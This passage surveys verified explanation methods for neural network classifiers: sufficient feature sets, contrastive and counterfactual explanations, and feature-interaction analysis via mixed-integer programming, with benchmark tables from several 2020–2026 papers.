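Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, run interval arithmetic before each test. In the earlier example at (0.5, 0.5), each free input can move by at most 0.1. When only x1 is free, interval arithmetic gives the score a lower bound of 0.9 − 2·0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, so x1 can stay free without a call to the solver. When both inputs are free, the bound is 0.8 − 2·0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is inconclusive, although the true minimum is 0.3. The solver then has to run, but it can use the new bounds, which are −0.2 and 0.2 for the second neuron instead of −1 and 1. It also no longer needs a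 binary variable for any neuron that the new bounds show to be stable.

On 64-pixel images of digits, this cut the total time for 180 images from 3,505 to 376 seconds for the largest network, which had six layers. For 20 MNIST images and another six-layer network, the time fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. However, 8 of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones, took longer than before. The solver took only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds on MNIST, so nearly all the time went into computing bounds and rewriting constraints. Faster code for these steps might therefore help more than a faster solver.

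Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, split the range of a feature at its midpoint and test each half separately. The class is constant over the whole range exactly when it is constant over both halves, so this gives the same answer as testing the whole range at once. If one half contains a counterexample, there is no need to test the other. Narrower ranges can also make neurons stable. For instance, if a lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.5, a neuron's pre-activation 2b − a can range from −0.3 to 0.8. In the upper half of b's range, where b is at least 0.35, the pre-activation is never negative, so the neuron is stable.

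Each additional feature doubles the number of parts, so Queiroz and colleagues split at most three, chosen at random, and tested this on five tabular datasets. Splitting didn't help networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. With four such layers, splitting three features cut the time by 37% on the credit data and 40% on the heart data, but raised it by 19% and 35% on two other datasets. Queiroz and colleagues link the time savings to the number of binary variables removed. That link seems weak, since the heart network had the largest saving but lost less than 5% of its binary variables.

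A third approach shrinks the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave similarly over the permitted inputs and keep track of the error this causes. For each class, the reduced network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the feature set is sufficient for the original network too.

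If the test fails on the reduced network, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there, the feature has to stay fixed. If it doesn't, the counterexample came from the merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tests again. In the worst case, repeated splitting restores the full network.

Bassan and colleagues allowed each pixel to change only within a fixed radius. The next table compares their method with ordinary deletion. Both methods use the same verifier. The last two columns show how many pixels were still in the set when the researchers stopped the computation early, after 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for photographs and 10,000 for traffic signs.

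| Images | Time, full network | Time, merged neurons | Pixels left, full network | Pixels left, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

They also checked two popular methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. The sets from the other method, SIS, were sufficient for 22%, 6% and 0%.

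### Hundreds of thousands of neurons

On large networks, some tests don't finish. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that earlier methods could compute sets with no unnecessary features only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. Their method, FaVeX, handles networks with up to 230,000.

When a test runs out of time, the algorithm usually keeps the feature fixed, which is safe because fixing more features can't make a sufficient set insufficient. But on De Palma and colleagues' largest networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per test, the verifier found no counterexamples. It proved that some pixels could vary and left all the others undecided.

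FaVeX instead lets the undecided pixels vary in all later tests. The search for counterexamples can then change more pixels, and most of the later tests end quickly. The results below are averages over three images. Digit pixels could change by up to 0.25 and colour values in the photographs by up to 16/255.

| Images | Undecided pixels in later tests | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Time |
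|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | fixed | 0 | 452 | 14,318 s |
| MNIST digits | free | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | fixed | 0 | 731 | 25,487 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | free | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

The pixels with a counterexample and the undecided pixels together still form a provably sufficient set, but FaVeX does not prove that every pixel in it is necessary. An undecided pixel may be unnecessary, and so may a pixel with a counterexample, because the counterexample may depend on changing undecided pixels that the final set holds fixed.

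The example network shows how this can happen. Suppose the verifier runs out of time on x1 at (0.5, 0.5), over the full square. FaVeX marks x1 as undecided and lets it vary while testing x2. It finds the counterexample (0, 0), which it attributes to x2, and returns both features, even though x1 alone is enough. De Palma and colleagues regard the pixels with counterexamples as the more important part of the explanation, and in one digit they see these pixels outlining a change into another digit. Counterexamples found this way may be a useful guide to which pixels are important, but they don't prove it.

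FaVeX also speeds up the tests. It first tries to free many features at once, halving the group whenever the verifier can't prove that the class stays the same. After the first failure on a single feature, it tests the rest one at a time. It reuses the branches of the previous test and starts each search for a counterexample from the best point found in the previous search, changing only the newly freed feature. On traffic signs, with a network of 20 ReLU neurons, the average time to find the same set of features fell from 518 seconds with one test per feature to 26 seconds.

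The order of deletion made a large difference there too. For each pixel, FaVeX computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over the other classes when only that pixel varies, and it frees the pixels with the largest bounds first. This left 352 pixels fixed on average, compared with 737 for the order used by an earlier method, VeriX. An improved version of VeriX's order, which uses only the predicted class's score, left 357 and did better than FaVeX's order on some digit networks.

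Even so, explaining a decision about one image takes more than an hour for the largest networks. Their designers trained them to be easy to verify, and De Palma and colleagues note that they are smaller than the networks used in many applications.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The test lets the free features take any combination of values, including combinations that never occur. A solver may keep an applicant's age in the set because the decision would change for a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Such counterexamples make sufficient sets larger than they need to be for real applicants. The problem is worse for images because almost every combination of pixel values looks like noise.

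Suppose the example network's inputs are the shares of a budget spent on two things, so x1 + x2 is always 1. The score is then always 0.5, and no feature needs to be fixed. But the test at (1, 0) kept both features because of the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0), which can't occur. The set was still correct, since a guarantee over all inputs also covers the realistic ones, but it wrongly made the decision seem to depend on both features.

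One response is to let the features vary only near their actual values, as Bassan and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues do. This excludes the most extreme combinations, but each pixel still varies independently of its neighbours within the permitted radius. The answer can also depend heavily on the radius, which someone has to choose. For any input not on the decision boundary, there is a radius small enough that no features need to be fixed. An empty set then shows only that the nearest input with a different class lies outside that radius.

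We can also add what is known about the inputs to the MIP. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses background knowledge this way to rule out impossible inputs. A rule such as "years of employment cannot exceed age minus 15" is already a linear constraint, and so is x1 + x2 = 1. Extra constraints can only remove counterexamples, so every sufficient set stays sufficient and the smallest one cannot grow. But the guarantee now depends on the constraints being true. If a rule comes from patterns in past records, the next applicant may break it. For images, nobody can write constraints that describe exactly the pictures that look like digits.

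Rocha Filho and colleagues address the related complaint that a set of exact values applies to very few cases. They point out that a medical finding for patients who are exactly 180 cm tall and 56 years old is less informative than one for heights from 175 to 185 cm and ages from 50 to 60. They therefore replace each fixed value with a range. The ranges show how narrowly each feature in the set must be constrained, although the test still includes impossible inputs.

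Their first method, Onestep, starts from a sufficient set and widens the range of one feature at a time. It uses the solver to find the nearest higher value at which the class can change, extends the range to just short of that value, then does the same for lower values. At (1, 0), with x2 still fixed at 0, x1 can fall to 0.5. With x1 anywhere from 0.5 to 1, x2 can then rise to 0.5. Both features are still in the set, but the explanation now covers a quarter of the square instead of a single point.

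Widening one feature's range as far as possible can leave little room for the next. At (0.75, 0.25), Onestep first widens the range of x1 to between 0.25 and 1, after which x2 can only range from 0.25 to 0.5. The second method, Twostep, widens each range only part of the way, then widens them fully in a second round. If it goes halfway in the first round, it ends with x1 between 0.375 and 1 and x2 between 0.125 and 0.5. These ranges cover 23% of the square, compared with 19% for Onestep.

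Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets, using neural networks and support vector machines, another type of classifier. Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases but took 55.65% longer to compute.

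## Finding the change that alters a decision

A refused loan applicant may care more about what would have to change for the network to approve the loan than about which entries determined the decision. The usual answer is a counterfactual, an input similar to the original that the network classifies differently. The features that differ between the two inputs form a contrastive set.

### Why and why not

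A set of features is contrastive exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient, so the test for sufficient sets also finds contrastive sets.

In the example network, changing either feature alone can alter the class at (1, 0), so {x1} and {x2} are both contrastive and the only sufficient set is {x1, x2}. At (0.5, 0.5), over the full square, either feature alone is sufficient, so the class changes only if both features change.

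These are two cases of a general duality. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive set, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. The same holds with the two kinds of set swapped.

The search for a smallest sufficient set already used one half of this, namely that a sufficient set must fix at least one feature that changed in each counterexample. For the converse, suppose a set shares a feature with every contrastive set. Then the features outside it contain no contrastive set, so changing them cannot alter the class, and the set is sufficient.

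Given a complete list of either the minimal sufficient sets or the minimal contrastive sets, one can work out the other list without the network. For the score 2a + b + c − 2 at (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets were {a} and {b, c}. A contrastive set must include a feature from each, so the minimal ones are {a, b} and {a, c}. Lowering a and b to 0 changes the score to −1, whereas lowering only a leaves it at 0, which still counts as positive.

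*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) treats sufficient sets as answers to "why this class?" and contrastive sets as answers to "why not another?". *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the duality between the two to earlier work in model-based diagnosis, which identifies the faulty parts that could explain a machine's behaviour.

### What to change and what to keep

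An applicant needs to know what the new values should be and what happens if something else changes in the meantime. A contrastive set doesn't include this information. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an algorithm that provides it.

The first stage starts with every feature free to change. It returns one feature at a time to its original value and uses the solver to check whether the remaining free features can still alter the class. If they can, the feature stays fixed; otherwise, it becomes free again. The features still free at the end form a minimal contrastive set. The last input the solver found, called the witness, gives their new values.

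The second stage applies the deletion algorithm to the witness, but tries to free only the unchanged features. Those that it can't free have to stay fixed to guarantee the new class. It doesn't need to test the changed features, because if one of them could be freed without losing the new class, it could also go back to its original value, and the contrastive set would not have been minimal.

Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the first stage tests x2 first. With x2 fixed at 0, lowering x1 to 0 still changes the class, so x2 keeps its value. Fixing x1 as well would leave the input unchanged, so x1 has to change, and the witness is (0, 0). The second stage holds x1 at 0 and frees x2, but (0, 1) is positive, like the original input, so x2 has to stay fixed. The explanation is "set x1 to 0 and keep x2 at 0".

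That describes a single input, but an explanation can cover many. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a rule with three yes-or-no inputs, a, b and c, that outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1. At (1, 0, 0) the output is 0. One explanation is that changing c to 1 makes the output 1, whatever a and b are. Another is that changing b to 1 and keeping a at 1 makes the output 1, whatever c is.

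The algorithm accepts any witness, and the solver often returns one that has barely crossed the decision boundary. At (1, 0), it might lower x1 only to 0.4999. Raising x2 by more than 0.0001 would then restore the original decision, whereas with x1 at 0, x2 would have to rise by 0.5. An optional step therefore solves one MIP to find the witness with the largest lead for the new class, changing only the features in the contrastive set. The resulting change can be bigger than necessary.

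### Comparison with search methods

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. They trained a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons on each dataset, then used Gurobi on a laptop to explain 3,755 predictions. Every run finished, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. An average of 2.06 features had to change, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 25.

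Far more features had to stay fixed, 20.6 on average. Only 17.4% of features were free to take any value, and 21.8% of the explanations covered only the witness. The optional step improved these figures to 22.2% and 11.8%. They also varied widely between datasets, and even with that step the share of free features ranged from 3% to 89%.

The next table compares the first version, without the optional step, with three methods that search for a single counterfactual. DiCE, in the mode used here, samples changes at random and then trims them. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the input. Wachter's method minimises a weighted sum of the distance and the error in reaching the new class.

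| Method | Valid answers, of 3,755 | Features changed | Features changed by exact method, same cases | Exact method changed no more features | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 79.9% | 0.41 s |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 1.88 | 97.2% | 27.55 s |
| Wachter | 3,357 | 20.12 | 1.98 | 99.7% | 4.16 s |

Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to Wachter's method, which minimises the size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE did almost as well as the exact method on average and changed fewer features in about a fifth of the cases. On promoters, a dataset of DNA sequences, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average, against 6.1 for the exact method.

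This is possible because a minimal contrastive set need not be the smallest one. For example, the score used earlier, 2a + b + c − 2, gives the negative class at (0, 0, 0). If the first stage starts by dropping a, changing b and c can still change the class, so the stage ends with {b, c}, even though changing a alone would have been enough.

The second stage works on any counterfactual, including those from the search methods. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to all of them, this time testing the changed features too. If a changed feature is free, it could have kept its original value, so the method recommended an unnecessary change.

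| Source of the counterfactual | Features left free | No feature free | Shown to include an unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method, with optional step | 22.2% | 11.8% | never |
| DiCE | 22.1% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 8.6% | 37.8% | 6.1% |
| Wachter | 19.7% | 7.5% | 82.6% |

Ignatiev and colleagues regard the unnecessary changes as a practical weakness of extending other methods this way. But the test also shows which changes to drop, and the input stays in the new class when they are all dropped at once. On these networks, running DiCE and then the exact second stage would therefore give explanations about as good as those of the full exact method, but would take 0.66 seconds per explanation compared with 0.39 for the full exact method.

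### The nearest counterfactual

The change that alters the fewest features may not be the smallest. At (0.6, 0.6), the class becomes negative if x1 alone rises to just over 0.9, or if both inputs rise to just over 0.75. The second change is half as large under the largest-coordinate distance, and the two are equal under the summed distance.

*Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) uses MIP to find a counterfactual that is provably the nearest under a chosen distance. The problem is the same as finding the nearest adversarial example, with extra constraints to suit records about people. A feature with several categories, such as type of employment, gets one binary variable per category, and these must add up to 1. If age can only increase, a constraint requires the new age to be at least the old one. To change as few features as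 possible, the solver minimises the sum of a set of binary variables, one per feature, each of which must equal 1 if its feature's value changes.

One version of the method minimises the distance directly. The other starts with a very small distance limit, doubles it until a counterfactual exists within it, and then narrows the range by repeated halving. Small limits keep the neurons' bounds tight, which makes each problem easier to solve.

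Mohammadi and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 10 neurons on data about income, credit and criminal defendants. With 500 people in each test, the direct version found closer counterfactuals than DiCE and took much less time, though they ran DiCE in a slower, gradient-based mode. As the networks got larger, DiCE's running time grew more slowly than the direct version's, but its counterfactuals were still much farther from the original inputs.

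In theory, the exact methods always find a counterfactual if one exists. But on deeper networks for the defendant data, the direct version gave a valid answer in 99.1% of cases on average, the step-by-step version in 93.7%, and DiCE in 96.4%. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the exact methods' failures to numerical errors in the solver.

### Fast search without a proof

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for doing without the proof. Its method, also called DASH, starts at the original input and tries changing one feature at a time. At the most promising points, it uses the linear formula of the current piece to calculate where the decision boundary should be. The result is exact if the path to the boundary stays within that piece. DASH keeps up to 16 points for the next round, stops after at most ten rounds, and then moves the best counterfactual as close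 to the original as it can. Every point it tries obeys the limits on which features may change and how.

The formula of a single piece can be misleading about which changes alter the decision. Suppose that at (0.4, 0.4) both inputs may only increase. The local formula, x1 + x2 − 0.5, implies that any increase makes the classification more firmly positive. But DASH also tries each feature at the ends of its permitted range. Raising x1 to 1 moves the point across the diagonal, where the formula is 1.5 − x1 − x2. Following that formula leads to the boundary at x1 + x2 = 1.5.

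Pal and colleagues compared DASH with nine other search methods on four tabular datasets, using networks with 2 to 32 layers of 64 neurons and three distance measures. In 94.6% of the 9,000 cases, DASH came within 5% of the shortest distance found by any of the ten methods. The next best method did so in 41.1%. DASH's median time was 0.06 seconds.

They also ran both of Mohammadi and colleagues' exact versions on the shallower networks, with a 60-second limit. Under the summed distance, the step-by-step version proved its answer optimal in 94.5% of cases with two layers, 46.8% with four and 31.5% with eight. With four layers, it found a valid counterfactual in 81% of cases, so it often ran out of time before it could prove the one it had found was optimal.

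Across all three distances, an exact version proved the optimum in 3,448 cases. DASH found a valid counterfactual in all of them, and 82.7% of its counterfactuals were within 1% of the optimal distance. Under the summed distance, the worst of its 1,071 counterfactuals was 15% farther away than the optimum. The solver could finish these cases, so they are probably easier than average. For most of the deeper networks, nobody knows how far DASH is from the optimum.

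An adapted adversarial attack outperformed DASH on a wider network for gene activity data, with more than 100,000 parameters, under the straight-line and largest-coordinate distances. The attack came within 5% of the best known distance in every case, while DASH did so in 69% to 87% of cases, depending on the distance and the hardware.

For an applicant trying to get a loan approved, a change 1% or even 5% larger than necessary is usually good enough. Distance is only a rough measure of effort anyway, since it puts a raise in salary and a move to another city on the same scale.

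A proof matters more when there may be no way to change the decision. If x2 is fixed at (0.5, 0.5), no value of x1 changes the class, and the solver can prove this. DASH found no valid counterfactual in 0.6% of its cases, but that alone does not show whether one exists. An applicant told that nothing within their control would help has good reason to ask for the proof. Exact distances also matter to a regulator comparing how far two groups of applicants are from approval, because a search method could overestimate the distance more for one group than for the other.

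### Changes a person can make

A counterfactual can be provably the nearest and still be useless. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, show this with a linear classifier of credit risk. The nearest counterfactual for one applicant had a negative credit amount. After they limited the number of changes and specified which features could change and how, one suggestion was to change only the applicant's age.

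They then required every counterfactual to be a weighted average of real records from the desired class, or close to one. This takes only linear constraints, because the weights must be at least 0 and add up to 1. The suggestions became more realistic but required larger changes. For a neural network trained on home equity loans, the share of features left unchanged fell from 92% to 75%, and the average distance roughly quadrupled.

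An average of real records can still be unrealistic. If the negative records for the example network lie near (0, 0) and (1, 1), some of their averages are far from both groups. Maragno and colleagues suggest dividing the records into clusters and averaging only within each cluster.

Changing one feature may affect another. In the credit data, the length of a loan influences its amount, so a counterfactual that changes only the length may describe a loan that nobody would offer. Maragno and colleagues trained a small network to predict this effect and added the network to the MIP as constraints. Each added requirement, if correct, makes the counterfactual more realistic, but together the requirements can leave the MIP with no solution.

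Even a realistic target is hard to hit exactly. The nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, so someone who falls slightly short may still be refused. The explanations from Ignatiev and colleagues don't solve this, because they apply only if about 20 features keep their exact values, and a borrower's age and bank balance will soon change.

*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for a box of counterfactuals, so the advice might be to raise a salary to anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200. The method alternates between two MIPs. The first finds the nearest input that keeps the desired class under every small shift in a list, which initially contains only "no shift". The second looks for a shift within the box that makes the input lose that class. If it finds one, that shift joins the list and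 the first MIP runs again.

In the example network, (0.1, 0.1) is negative. Suppose we want a positive input that stays positive when each coordinate shifts by up to 0.05. The first MIP might return (0.25, 0.25), which lies on the boundary. The second finds that lowering both coordinates by 0.05 gives a score of −0.1. Adding this shift to the list constrains x1 + x2 to be at least 0.6 in the first MIP, which might then return (0.3, 0.3). The lowest score in the box around that point is 0, which still counts as positive, so the search ends. Each coordinate can now be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35 without changing the decision, but the summed distance from the original input is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

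Each new shift adds another copy of the network to the first MIP, so the method quickly becomes slow. For boxes that extend 0.05 in each direction and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it averaged 1.8 seconds on a dataset with 4 features. On a dataset with 34 features, it reached the 1,000-second time limit in 10 of 20 cases.

Maragno and colleagues compared their method with an earlier gradient-based one on two datasets, with 4 and 8 features. The task was to find counterfactuals at least 0.2 from the boundary in straight-line distance. The earlier method failed in all 10 attempts on each dataset, while theirs succeeded every time on the first and in 8 of 10 attempts on the second.

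A box protects the applicant against small deviations from the advice, but not against changes to the network. A lender may retrain its network before the applicant has saved enough or found a better-paid job. Maragno and colleagues prove that for a box of any size, there are cases in which an arbitrarily small change to a classifier's weights makes the recommended input fail.

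## Feature interactions: nine tabular datasets

Some decisions change only when several features change together. In the example network at (0.5, 0.5), no change to x1 or x2 alone alters the class. Features interact when their joint effect on the score differs from the sum of their separate effects. A decision can require a joint change even without interaction, because the separate effects may each be too small to alter the class but large enough when added together.

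### Four corners of a rectangle

Let one feature change from a to a′ and another from b to b′, while all the others stay fixed. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect leaves

f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b).

This quantity is the second difference. It is −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2 over the corners of the example network's square. Raising either input alone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, but raising both adds 0 instead of 2.

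*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the second difference to detect interactions. It is 0 exactly when a plane passes through all four points, so it is always 0 when all four points lie in one linear piece. An interaction therefore requires points in more than one piece, but this is not sufficient. For example, ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(b − 0.5) has four pieces, but its second difference is always 0 because each neuron depends on only one feature. In the example network, the first neuron is linear over the whole square, so the second neuron produces the entire second difference of −2.

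The predicted class can have an interaction even when the score has none. For example, the score a + b − 1.5, where a and b are each 0 or 1, has no interaction, but it is positive only at (1, 1). If the output is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative, its second difference over the four corners is 1.

Whether two features interact can depend on the values of the other features. For ReLU(a + b + c − 2), the second difference in a and b over the corners is 0 when c = 0 and 1 when c = 1. With p features that each take one of two values, there are 2ᵖ⁻² combinations of the other features' values for every pair. Tsang and colleagues check only two of these, one with the other features at their actual values and one with them at a neutral baseline. This can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are at their actual values and the rest are at the baseline.

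### Four linked copies of the network

Sampling rectangles can reveal an interaction but cannot prove that none exists. A MIP can prove that there is no interaction by encoding several copies of the network at once.

Such copies are already common in verification. For example, a verifier can check that a score never falls when income rises by comparing the network's outputs at two inputs that differ only in income. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) expresses several properties of this kind in a form that existing verifiers accept. One small auxiliary network generates the linked inputs, and another checks the outputs. The paper's definition allows any number of copies.

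The second difference needs four copies of the network. The input variables are a, a′, b, b′ and one shared list c of values for the remaining features. The MIP encodes the network at (a, b, c), (a′, b, c), (a, b′, c) and (a′, b′, c), and each copy has its own binary variables. The second difference is a linear combination of the four scores, so the solver can maximise or minimise it. Swapping a and a′ reverses its sign, so we also require a ≤ a′ and b ≤ b′.

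For the example network over the full square, the minimum is −2 and the maximum is 0. Because the maximum is 0, the inputs never reinforce each other. With both inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, the minimum is −0.8. With both between 0 and 0.5, the minimum and maximum are both 0. Whenever both are 0 over a box of inputs, the score there is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the first feature and a part that doesn't depend on the second.

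Four copies mean four times as many binary variables, and bounding the copies jointly is important. For the score a + b on the unit square, each copy ranges from 0 to 2, so separate bounds allow a second difference anywhere from −4 to 4, although the true value is always 0. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for two copies by also bounding the difference between the two versions of each neuron and branching on whether that difference is positive or negative. On 817 problems, this settled more cases in less time than branching on individual neurons, though the method can still fail to reach an answer. There appear to be no published experiments with four copies, so nobody knows how large a network the construction can handle.

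### Networks built from small terms

Another approach is to build the network so that its interactions are known in advance. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so no features interact in its score. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study a more general form,

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T),

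where each term f_T is a small network that reads only the features in a set T. Two features can interact only if some term reads both. The order of the model is the largest number of features in any term.

Without interactions, the smallest sufficient set is easy to find. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) compute how far each feature can lower the score on its own, then free features from the smallest drop upwards until the total would exceed the score. For 2a + b + c − 2 at (1, 1, 1), the score is 2 and the drops are 2, 1 and 1. Freeing b and c uses up the whole score and leaves {a}, the smallest set. The deletion algorithm could end with {b, c} instead. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to bound each drop just closely enough to order the features. This step runs in parallel for all features, and the search then needs only logarithmically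 many further queries. Refaeli and colleagues give the worst case as linearly many.

With interactions, the drops no longer add up in this way. Refaeli and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, for some fixed order of interaction, finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. The proof starts from a logical formula that is true when at least one condition on a list holds. Each condition becomes a term that outputs 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a bias of −0.5, the score is positive exactly when the formula is true, so finding a smallest sufficient set also solves a hard problem about the formula.

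The printed proof has a gap because it limits every condition to a fixed length but also requires one condition to include every variable, which would leave too few variables for the problem to be hard. This looks repairable if the formula problem stays hard when only the other conditions are short. With n variables, n single-feature terms can each add 1 when their part of the long condition holds, while each short condition adds n when it holds. A bias of 0.5 − n then gives the right sign. The theorem also does not specify what interaction order is enough for hardness, so it is unclear whether the problem is already hard for models with only pairwise interactions, which most of the experiments use.

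### Letting each term vary separately

Refaeli and colleagues avoid the hard problem by using a stricter test. They illustrate it with three binary features and two terms, one depending on x1 and x2 and the other on x2 and x3. At (1, 0, 1), the terms are −2 and 3, so the score is 1. If x2 changes to 1, the terms become 3 and −2 and the score is still 1, so the set {x1, x3} is sufficient.

The stricter test lets x2 take a different value in each term. With x2 = 0 in the first and x2 = 1 in the second, both terms are −2 and the total is −4, so {x1, x3} fails. Refaeli and colleagues call a set that passes this test strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, because real inputs are the special case in which each feature has the same value in every term. But the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the smallest sufficient one.

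This lets the algorithm compute each term's worst case separately. For every term and every subset of its features, it needs the largest drop that freeing the subset can cause. A set is strongly sufficient exactly when the drops from all terms add up to no more than the score's distance from 0. In the example, the drops of 0 and 5 add up to more than the score of 1.

A MIP then minimises the number of fixed features. It has one binary variable per feature, equal to 1 if the feature stays fixed. It also has one for each subset of each term's features, equal to 1 if exactly that subset is free. Constraints keep the two kinds of variable consistent and limit the total drop.

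A verifier handles the network terms and returns a lower and an upper bound on each drop, so this program, unlike the earlier ones, contains no neurons. The algorithm solves the MIP once with the upper bounds and once with the lower ones. The solution with the upper bounds is always strongly sufficient. If both solutions fix the same number of features, the upper-bound solution is also the smallest such set. Otherwise the verifier halves the uncertain ranges and the algorithm solves the MIP again with the new bounds. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model.

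A second version finds the smallest ordinary sufficient set. It merges terms that share features into groups, so that no feature belongs to two groups. In the three-feature example, both terms go into one group, x2 has a single value again, and {x1, x3} passes. The number of subsets doubles with every feature added to a group, so this version needs interactions sparse enough to keep the groups small.

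### Results on the nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues trained models with single-feature and pair terms on nine public datasets with 8 to 30 features. They explained the predictions for the test records, allowing changes of up to 0.1 in each feature after scaling. For comparison, they ran the deletion algorithm with the features in a fixed order and in order of sensitivity, starting with those that affect the score least. All methods used the same verifier.

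The first table covers models with a term for every pair of features. For these models, the MIP searches for strongly sufficient sets, while deletion searches for ordinary sufficient sets. Set sizes are average percentages of the features, and times are average seconds per record.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Size, MIP | Size, fixed order | Size, by sensitivity | Time, MIP | Time, fixed order | Time, by sensitivity |
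|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86.4% | 25.7 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 63 | 2,200 | 2,267 |
| Bike Sharing | 92.3% | 33.5 | 36.3 | 44.5 | 61 | 1,137 | 2,666 |
| Breast Cancer | 98.2% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 127 | 3,082 | 3,099 |
| California Housing | 88.9% | 19.7 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 72 | 19 | 18 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 67.4% | 50.6 | 50.3 | 39.9 | 26 | 2,805 | 1,806 |
| Diabetes | 72.7% | 10.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 38 | 169 | 142 |
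| German Credit | 72.5% | 64.9 | 77.7 | 73.9 | 137 | 3,550 | 3,570 |
| Heart Disease | 85.2% | 29.1 | 27.1 | 34.2 | 131 | 2,766 | 3,369 |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 72.5% | 38.4 | 72.0 | 77.5 | 910 | 3,596 | 3,600 |

The MIP finds the smallest sets on four of the nine datasets and is fastest on all but California Housing. Its speed advantage is more convincing than its size advantage. Deletion often ran out of time, finishing only 4 of the 200 German Credit records in the fixed order, so some of the averages may cover different records. Deletion's verifier also propagated bounds without branching, so it can fail to recognise that a set is sufficient and keep unnecessary features.

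On the Adult data, the MIP has no size advantage over VeriX+, a better competitor that tries to free whole blocks of features with one query. VeriX+ explanations averaged 25.5% of the features, against 25.7% for the MIP. But VeriX+ took a median of 332 seconds, compared with 18 for the MIP, and finished 7,562 of the 9,769 records, compared with the MIP's 9,665.

The next table is for models with sparse interactions, where the MIP looks for the smallest ordinary sufficient sets.

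| Dataset | Accuracy | Size, MIP | Size, fixed order | Size, by sensitivity | Time, MIP | Time, fixed order | Time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.5% | 19.5 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 867 | 1,070 | 1,090 |
| Bike Sharing | 91.6% | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 243 | 582 | 2,216 |
| Breast Cancer | 98.2% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 46 | 172 | 166 |
| California Housing | 87.8% | 15.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
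| COMPAS | 68.0% | 19.7 | 31.5 | 23.7 | 40 | 1,334 | 168 |
| Diabetes | 72.7% | 8.8 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 69 | 79 | 59 |
| German Credit | 72.5% | 31.3 | 66.3 | 54.8 | 216 | 3,064 | 1,620 |
| Heart Disease | 85.2% | 18.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 183 | 921 | 1,445 |
| HELOC | 74.1% | 21.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 710 | 2,991 | 3,216 |

The MIP finds the smallest sets on every dataset. The difference is large for HELOC and German Credit but negligible for Breast Cancer and California Housing. The MIP is slower than deletion on California Housing and slower than the sensitivity order on Diabetes.

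Some of the sets are small because the permitted changes are small. The Breast Cancer sets average 1.6% of 30 features, or about half a feature, so more than half of the records have an empty set. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous features in the Heart Disease data vary over their full range, the average strongly sufficient set grew from 29.1% to 61.2% of the features.

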